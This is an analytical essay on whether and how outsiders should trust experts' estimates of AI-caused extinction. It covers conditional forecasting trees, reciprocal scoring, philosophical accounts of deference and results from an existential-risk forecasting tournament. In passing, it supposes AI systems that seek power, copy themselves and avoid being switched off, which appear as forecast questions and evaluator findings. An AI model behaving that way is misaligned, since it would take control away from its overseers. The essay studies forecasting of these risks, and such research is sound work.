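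A p(doom) commits its owner to expectations about nearer events. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 10%, and they think there is a 20% chance of a warning sign by 2030 that would raise it to 30%. Futures with the warning sign then contribute 20% × 30%, or 6 percentage points, of the 10%. The other 4 points must come from the 80% of futures without it, so if the sign does not appear by 2030, their estimate has to fall to 5%. In 2030, other people can score the 20% forecast and check whether the person has revised their p(doom) to 30% or 5% accordingly.

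Cosmos Institute favours testable claims of this sort, such as claims about when AI systems deceive, but objects that no model connects them to extinction. The objection is correct, because a forecaster can predict every warning sign and still be wrong about how much each one matters for the risk of extinction.

### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the nearer-term questions that matter most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A conditional tree starts with the probability of a distant event, in this case AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It then branches at earlier events, and each branch shows how that probability would change.

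The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and that they thought at least 10% likely, usually for three successive dates. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. For example, one expert worried that people might lose control of their lives to automated administration. The resulting question covers several ways this could happen by 2030, including AI systems that keep 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

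To measure the value of a question, the team asked forecasters how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. A question is valuable if its answer is expected to change the forecaster's mind, so a question about a shocking but almost impossible event has little value. The team expressed the value as a percentage of the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty about extinction. One superforecaster gave the event in the administrative question a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so the question had a value of 25% for that person.

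Eight superforecasters with an average p(doom) of 0.25% spent about a minute on each question. Their answers helped the team choose a shortlist of questions for fuller answers. Eleven experts with an average p(doom) of 16.8% each answered a few of the shortlisted questions.

| Event | Deadline | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
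| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
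| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

For superforecasters, the questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the same superforecasters helped pick its shortlist, while the team chose the website questions for their popularity. The 3.6% average for the administrative question also comes mostly from one person, who valued it at 25%, and without that answer the average is about 0.5%.

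More importantly, the values are low. No question due by 2030 had a value as high as 4% for either group. Experts expected to learn much more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. In a related project with 22 participants, the concerned participants put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 25% on average, and the sceptics at 0.1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the best short-term question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap by 2030.

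A rare event could still change people's estimates a lot. The sceptics in that project gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would raise their p(doom) from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, by the same arithmetic as before, their p(doom) would fall only to 0.09%.

All these values depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. Many forecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study were at first inconsistent, giving a higher probability to a warning sign and extinction together than to extinction alone. Two superforecasters later raised their p(doom), one of them from 1% to 4.2%, which brought the average of those who answered again to 0.94%. The shortlisted questions begin to resolve in 2030, and the team suggests surveying the participants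 again then to see whether they revise their estimates as they said they would.

### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

Another proposal is to score forecasters against each other instead of waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, and each person tries to predict the median forecast of another group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural answer to converge on is the most accurate one.

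Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. So reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when there is no outcome to score, at least on subjects where careful research leads different people to similar answers.

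The problem is that the reward depends on how close a forecast is to other people's forecasts, not on how close it is to the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They win if all three do serious modelling and say 500 million, but also if all three do no work and say zero. The proposed remedy is to include people known to work hard and care about accuracy. This addresses laziness, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

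A second study shows that forecasters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact with each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Yet the forecasters' median prediction for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

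For p(doom), the choice of panel would largely decide who scores best. Someone who believes 10% but is scored on matching the superforecasters in the tree study should report about 0.25%. If scored on matching the experts, the same person should report about 17%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. That use is more defensible, but forecasts of extinction have no ordinary accuracy score to supplement.

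Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for an unpublished test result inside an AI company. Nobody on the other team can find that result, so an insider who had seen it would score best by forecasting as if they hadn't.

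## When deference is justified, and whether anyone is an expert on doom

Someone who can check neither the reasoning behind a p(doom) nor its outcome can still adopt the view of a person who knows more, as most people do with a medical diagnosis. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it means to defer to another person's probability. They mostly write about weather forecasters and doctors rather than AI, but their conditions for deference also apply to an outsider considering whether to adopt Hubinger's 10%.

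### Full deference

An outsider defers fully to an expert about an event X if, for every value of p,

P(X, given that the expert's credence in X is p) = p

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of deferring to a local weather forecaster. If she gives rain a 60% probability, so does he. Full deference is very demanding because it has to hold whatever the expert might say. Elga would follow a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He thinks full deference is rarely reasonable, partly for this reason and partly because people should be less than certain that they can pick good advisers. An outsider who would accept a 10% probability of doom from an AI researcher but dismiss 99.99% as absurd is not deferring fully, because they are still using their own judgment of what is plausible.

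The usual justification for copying an expert's probability is that relying on a well-calibrated forecast is as sensible as relying on a known frequency. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that laypeople seldom know in which direction experts err, and should still expect to do better by copying them than by keeping an ignorant opinion. However, Roussos notes that calibration to frequencies does not help with an event that happens only once.

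The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what the information supports. Someone can be one without the other. For example, Elga's forecaster might have all the weather data but be too drunk to interpret it. An Anthropic employee who has studied an unreleased model is a database expert on that model. The access that impressed Axios is a reason to trust such people's information, but it doesn't show whether they are better than other people at turning that information into a probability of extinction.

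### Whether the expert's view should replace your own

Philosophers also disagree about whether outsiders who defer to an authority should still weigh their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief should replace those reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver is still in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law.

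The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If you are wrong more often than some authority and respond by giving its opinion extra weight, your own opinion will still sometimes outweigh it, and in those cases you will make mistakes at your old rate. You can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

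Lackey thinks people should treat an expert's word as one more piece of evidence, as a juror does when hearing experts from both sides. One of Lackey's objections to Zagzebski is the case of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski can reply that such advice shows the doctor is not an authority. But the patient can only recognise the advice as outrageous by comparing it with other things they know, and those are the reasons they were supposed to set aside. Lackey also points out that people could beat the rats by following an authority except when they know the authority is wrong.

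The decisive objection to deference on p(doom) is that the authorities disagree. An outsider can't adopt two different probabilities for the same event, and as Roussos notes, someone who defers to each expert in turn ends up with the last one's figure. A reader who deferred first to Yampolskiy and then to the superforecasters would go from 99.99% to 0.38%, and in the opposite order would end at 99.99%. Lackey's approach at least lets the reader use both estimates.

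Experts' doubts about themselves cause another problem. *Deference done better* shows that the standard rules for deferring fail when an expert is "modest", meaning less than certain of deserving deference. An outsider who copies all of a modest expert's opinions must also copy the expert's doubt about being worth copying, which conflicts with the certainty that the rules require. Hinton is modest in this sense. He says that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, and an outsider who trusts him completely has to trust that remark too. *Deference done better* proposes counting someone as deferring if they would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on their own. This standard is easier to meet because the expert only has to be a better guide than the outsider.

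Lackey also expects experts to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, although she hasn't seen the test results and only heard the diagnosis in passing from a competent colleague. The specialist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't explain it if the patient asked. By this standard, a p(doom) in a short social media post is weak expert testimony until its author explains it, even if the author has good reasons for it.

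### Four premises

The case for full deference on p(doom) depends on four claims:

1. Some people judge the probability of doom better than outsiders do.
2. Outsiders can tell who these people are.
3. The figures these people publish match what their knowledge supports.
4. The outsider has nothing relevant to add.

If all four were true, an outsider would have no reason to depart from an expert's estimate. Even if they are only partly true, the estimate may deserve some weight.

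### Whether anyone judges the question better

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* after a long attempt to settle their differences. Kahneman was known for showing how badly experts' intuition can go wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuition worked very well. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and a chance to learn those patterns through long practice with good feedback. Fire commanders see many burning buildings and soon find out whether they judged one correctly. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts lack these conditions, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

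No one has had practice with feedback at predicting human extinction. But several groups get feedback on something related to it.

| Group | What they get feedback on | What they lack for p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | whether a new model or training method works | practice at predicting effects on a whole society |
| AI safety researchers | how existing models behave in tests | experience of a system that people couldn't shut down |
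| Forecasters | questions that resolve within months or a few years | technical knowledge, and results for forecasts decades ahead |
| Risk analysts | common failures and near misses in industries such as aviation | data on systems more capable than people |

Kahneman and Klein stress that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, often without noticing where their skill ends. A machine-learning researcher probably has good intuition about whether a training run will succeed, but their intuition about whether governments would contain a rogue system may be no better than a well-read journalist's, even though it may feel just as reliable.

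Gold makes a related complaint about Hubinger and Coxon. Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and both have worked in the field for less than a decade. Gold thinks people like them know about alignment but lack broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government and how complex systems fail. This is a reasonable complaint about the range of their experience, though hardly anyone has experience of all these subjects. Their youth matters less, because thirty more years in the job would not have given them any feedback on extinction.

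Deferring on parts of the question may therefore make more sense. In Carlsmith's argument, machine-learning researchers are probably the best judges of whether powerful planning systems are feasible, and safety researchers probably know best how hard it is to build one that doesn't seek power. Risk analysts and political scientists may know more about how people would respond after the first serious damage. An outsider could take the probability of each step from a different person, but someone would still have to judge how the steps fit together.

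Some philosophers are more pessimistic about experts in general. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This describes weather forecasters poorly. Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain why experts do well in some fields and badly in others, and extinction is clearly a subject on which experts have had little chance to improve their intuition.

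People with poor intuition about the total can still have useful knowledge. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman separates a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers are trying to answer, from its secondary questions, which are about what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers make of them. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a primary question. An expert in the strong sense knows a lot about both kinds, while an expert in the weak sense may know only about the secondary questions. Many safety researchers are experts on doom in the weak sense. They know which objections have standard replies, as Gowers found when he started reading, and this helps them avoid some bad reasons for a high or low figure. Nobody has shown that anyone, including them, is an expert in the strong sense.

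### Field's survey of AI experts

Many people who work on AI lack even this weaker expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 whom Field emailed. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning.

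| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals tend to want the same means, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should pursue what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want | 77% |
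| Logistic regression, a basic method in machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields, a more specialised one | 41% |

Field's abstract reports that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

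Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, an outsider should give more weight to the people who know it and are worried. But people who already fear AI may be more likely to read about instrumental convergence and to take a job in safety, in which case their familiarity is no sign that the literature persuades neutral readers. A survey that measures familiarity and worry at the same time can't separate these explanations.

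One part of the study comes closer to testing whether sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about powerful technology and the fourth a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clear effect beyond that of the news article. This is only weak evidence that sceptics have already heard the arguments, because each text took less than five minutes to read. Field concludes that many experts have a settled view of AI as either a tool that people can control or an agent that they can't.

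Sceptics can use the same kind of reasoning. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a critic could argue that their fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. Neither argument is strong with a sample like this. Field warns that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. For outsiders, the most important finding is that an "AI expert" can be somebody who has never studied the case for doom. Their opinion of the risk, worried or not, may be much less informed than their job title implies.

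### How an outsider could recognise an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree.

The first kind of evidence is the experts' arguments. A novice usually can't judge whether the technical premises are true, but can notice when one side in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice or good coaching. His warning applies to Yudkowsky and others who have argued about doom for many years and have heard nearly every objection. Their fluency shows that they know the debate, which is Goldman's weak kind of expertise. A sceptic new to the subject could lose a public debate to them and still be right about the risk.

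Goldman's second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, which is weaker if they all took their view from the same few people. The third is the judgement of people who assess experts, including through formal credentials. Goldman sees a credential as a sign that established authorities believe someone has mastered the field's basic methods and facts. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks. No comparable institution assesses people's ability to estimate the risk of extinction, and the field has no agreed method to assess them on.

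Goldman's fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. The fifth is past success, which he thinks may be the best kind. A novice in 2000 could not check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. A prediction of extinction never becomes checkable in this way, so a track record on doom would have to come from other predictions.

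C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields where even these methods fail. It calls a field "obvious" if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed, as a mechanic's customers can see whether the car starts. A field is "subtle" if only experts can tell good work from bad, as in number theory. Outsiders can still trust some subtle fields through their links to obvious ones. They can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A subtle field without such links is a "cognitive island", where only people who are already experts can recognise an expert.

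Nguyen doesn't discuss AI, but the distinction is useful here. Building AI is an obvious field, since anyone can see that a model answers questions or writes working software. Research on making current models behave is more subtle but has links to products that people use every day. Estimating the probability of extinction looks much more like an island, since no working product depends on whether Hubinger's figure should be 10% or 1%. The problem is even worse than on Nguyen's islands, where experts can at least recognise one another, because specialists in AI risk have no agreed way to tell who is good at estimating it.

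When it takes expertise to recognize an expert, people risk falling into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People with slightly mistaken views choose advisers who seem sensible to them, the advisers strengthen the mistake, and the next choice is worse. This can happen even if everyone is diligent and honest. An outsider who finds doom plausible will tend to think that Yudkowsky reasons well, and one who finds it silly will tend to think the same of LeCun. Each may then believe they are deferring to an expert when they are mostly hearing their own first impression repeated with more confidence.

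### Interests and self-selection

An expert's interests are often the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for an outsider to find. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Critics see a similar problem in AI companies' warnings, which could raise the companies' valuations or bring regulation that favours them. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get extremely rich. Ball calls the threat to humanity a story that the industry has imposed, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

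Coxon denied this in the thread announcing his resignation. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press. Companies do have reasons to sound calm, because a warning can alarm customers and bring unwanted regulation. It is therefore hard to say whether an AI company gains or loses commercially when one of its researchers says the technology might kill everyone, whereas a drug company always gains from a favourable study.

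Self-selection can skew opinion in a field even when everyone in it is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people study the risk, and 100 of them conclude that it is high. Half of these 100 go into AI safety, compared with 2% of the other 900. The field then has 50 people who think the risk is high and 18 who don't. In a survey of the field, 74% would say the risk is high, although only 10% of the people who studied it came to that conclusion. Careers in building AI probably select in the opposite direction, since people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a good reason to work on something else.

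People who have chosen a side also have something to lose by leaving it. Goldman suggests that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. AI safety research would attract less money if AI turned out to be harmless. On the other side, Huang runs a company that sells chips to AI developers, and a commentator who has spent years dismissing AI risk would lose credibility by changing their mind. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for novices to detect than one person's, because colleagues who confirm a claim may have the same bias.

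The same fact about insiders can be a reason to trust their judgment or to discount it. In The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks says that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more concerned. This may be because they see more of the evidence. They may also own more shares, or have joined early because they were already worried. Marks' remark doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

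Not all insiders accept the warnings. Linford (2026), in *Scientists and Insiders Counter the AI Doom Warnings*, summarises a BBC report in which anonymous staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the warnings vague and said they lacked a concrete pathway to extinction. This evidence is limited because the comments are anonymous and second-hand, and a vague warning can still be true. But the comments weaken the case for deferring to insiders because of their access, since these staff also work inside the companies and were not convinced.

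Linford argues that when the leading companies agree on a warning that would help them keep their lead, their agreement is first evidence of a shared interest, and only then evidence of danger. It can be evidence of both, but the more likely the companies would be to give the warning if there were no danger, the weaker the evidence of danger is.

### Whether the published figures match what experts know

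The third claim needed for full deference is that experts publish the figure their knowledge supports. Their published figures may be too low or too high. If Coxon is right, some executives state a lower risk in public than they believe. Hinton describes his number as more a warning than a forecast, and someone giving a warning may choose a number for its effect.

A sincere estimate can also be the wrong one to copy, because it combines an expert's evidence with the probability they assigned before seeing it. Suppose a researcher now gives a 10% chance of extinction. If they started at 1%, the evidence multiplied their odds by 11. If they started at 30%, it cut their odds to about a quarter of what they were. An outsider who starts at 1% and trusts only the researcher's evidence should move to 10% in the first case and to about 0.3% in the second, even though the published figure is 10% in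 both.

Roussos observes that experts can report more than a plain probability, including likelihood ratios and conditional probabilities, and that simple rules of deference handle only the plain probability. The other reports would often be more useful to outsiders. For example, a safety researcher could say that a certain test result is three times as likely if current alignment methods are going to fail as it is if they are going to work. An outsider could then apply that ratio to their own starting odds without adopting the researcher's.

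### What an outsider can add

The last claim is that the outsider knows nothing relevant that the expert doesn't. Elga imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. His forecaster doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't copy the 5%, but he also shouldn't ignore her. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru":

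P(X, given that the expert's credences are P′) = P′(X, given my extra information)

Many outsiders know something useful about politics, business or war. Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5% if governments regulate AI strictly and at 17.5% if they don't, and gives strict regulation a 20% chance. The researcher's overall figure is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 15%

An official who works on the legislation may have good grounds for thinking that strict regulation has a 60% chance. If the official accepts the researcher's two conditional figures, the overall risk is

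0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 10%

The official has deferred to the researcher on the technical question and still has a lower p(doom). Deferring on only part of the question requires the researcher to publish the conditional figures, and most people publish only a total. An outsider with no special knowledge of any part of the question has less to add, but can still allow for how the experts came to be in their field, which the experts may not have done themselves.

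### How far a warning should move an outsider

Since all four claims are only partly true, Lackey's approach is better for p(doom), and Bayes' rule gives a way to apply it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an expert would give a warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger were not real.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that we live in a high-risk world, where AI has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and a 90% chance that we live in a low-risk world, where it has a 1% chance. The outsider's p(doom) is then 5.9%. Now an expert warns the public.

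| Chance of the warning in a high-risk world | Chance in a low-risk world | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a high-risk world | New p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% | 25.5% |

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by each ratio gives new odds, which convert to the new probability of a high-risk world. The expert is equally likely to warn of a real danger in both rows, but the likelihood of a false alarm differs.

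Interests and self-selection affect how much a warning counts as evidence. Someone who has predicted doom for twenty years would probably have given the same warning this year whether the risk was high or low, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to one. A warning counts for more when it comes from someone who used to be reassuring or who loses money by giving it. Christiano's September 2026 statement is less surprising than Chivers's description of him suggests. Chivers presents him as someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023.

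An expert's silence is also evidence. In the second row of the table, the expert stays silent 10% of the time in a high-risk world and 90% of the time in a low-risk one. If such an expert knows the evidence, is free to speak and gives no warning, the probability of a high-risk world drops from 10% to about 1.2%.

News coverage makes the ratio harder to judge, because outsiders don't pick an insider in advance and wait to hear what they say. They hear from whoever speaks up. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 people with relevant knowledge, and in a low-risk world each has only a 0.1% chance of resigning in a given year with a public warning, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

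1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A resignation like Coxon's would then be nearly certain whether the risk was high or low, so an outsider would learn almost nothing about the risk from one person resigning with a warning. The outsider would learn more from how many people gave warnings and what evidence they offered.

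## Whether a good track record carries over to doom

An outsider deciding whom to trust on doom can look at how well each person has forecast other events. Goldman thought past success may be the best evidence of expertise, and superforecasters are called that because their past forecasts were unusually accurate. If people who forecast near-term events well have better judgement in general, outsiders should give more weight to their estimates of doom.

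Trusting good forecasters' estimates of doom because of their track record assumes that doom calls for the same skill as the questions they were scored on. Someone may forecast elections well because they read polls carefully, which doesn't help with a question that has no polls. They also need to have answered enough questions with known outcomes for others to tell their skill from luck. Even then, scores help an outsider choose between estimates only if accurate forecasters give different probabilities of doom from inaccurate ones. Scores wouldn't help if the estimates of both the best and the worst forecasters ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

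### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best data on this come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Karger, who helped run it, described the four stages in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first gave their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their numbers throughout, and they wrote about five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful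 explanations, and the organisers paid the writers cash prizes.

Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the final medians for AI. The experts in this table are the 30 or so who specialised in AI, and "extinction" includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
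| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from all causes at 6%, against the other group's 1%, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. The groups disagreed about risks for which no record of past events could settle the question.

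After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight even on these changes, because the usual significance test treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had been talking to each other and following the same news. He recalled one expert who based a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the exchange got no further.

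Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

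The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remembered hastily written notes, large anonymous teams and waits of more than a week for a reply. The two groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

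### The scores in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate on these. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the third percentile of participants.

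On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
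| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities are two to four times as high on every row, which is evidence that they understood AI progress better. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the strength of that evidence is closer to a single ratio of two to four than to the product of all four ratios. That product, about 65, would be strong evidence, but it applies only if the results are independent.

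On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have expected more change of every kind, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate. If so, their better forecasts of AI owe less to insight than they seem to.

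Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would get excellent scores on questions like these until a catastrophe happened, so a good score is limited evidence that someone can forecast doom.

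### What a correlation near zero can exclude

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the others.

With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, and a real correlation of 0.4 would almost certainly have been detected. Within this group, the best short-run forecasters did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of doom than the others. This counts against the popular argument that we can be calm because the best forecasters think doom is very unlikely, and equally against the claim that the best forecasters are the most worried.

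A weaker link could still exist. Each participant's score is partly luck, especially as the organisers required people to answer only a random selection of the shorter-run questions. Luck in the scores reduces the correlation that researchers can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, and the study could easily miss it. Among the 30 or so AI experts alone, even an observed correlation of 0.35 would not be significant. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which makes any effect of skill harder to see. The public sample widens the range of skill but doesn't reveal a pattern. When asked for percentages, its much less accurate members gave extinction by AI a median of 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38%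 and the experts' 3%.

The main reason for the null result may be that worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts. If two people expect the same things by 2024, results from 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. Before the scores came in, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of outcomes to settle the matter. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups do differ on one of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

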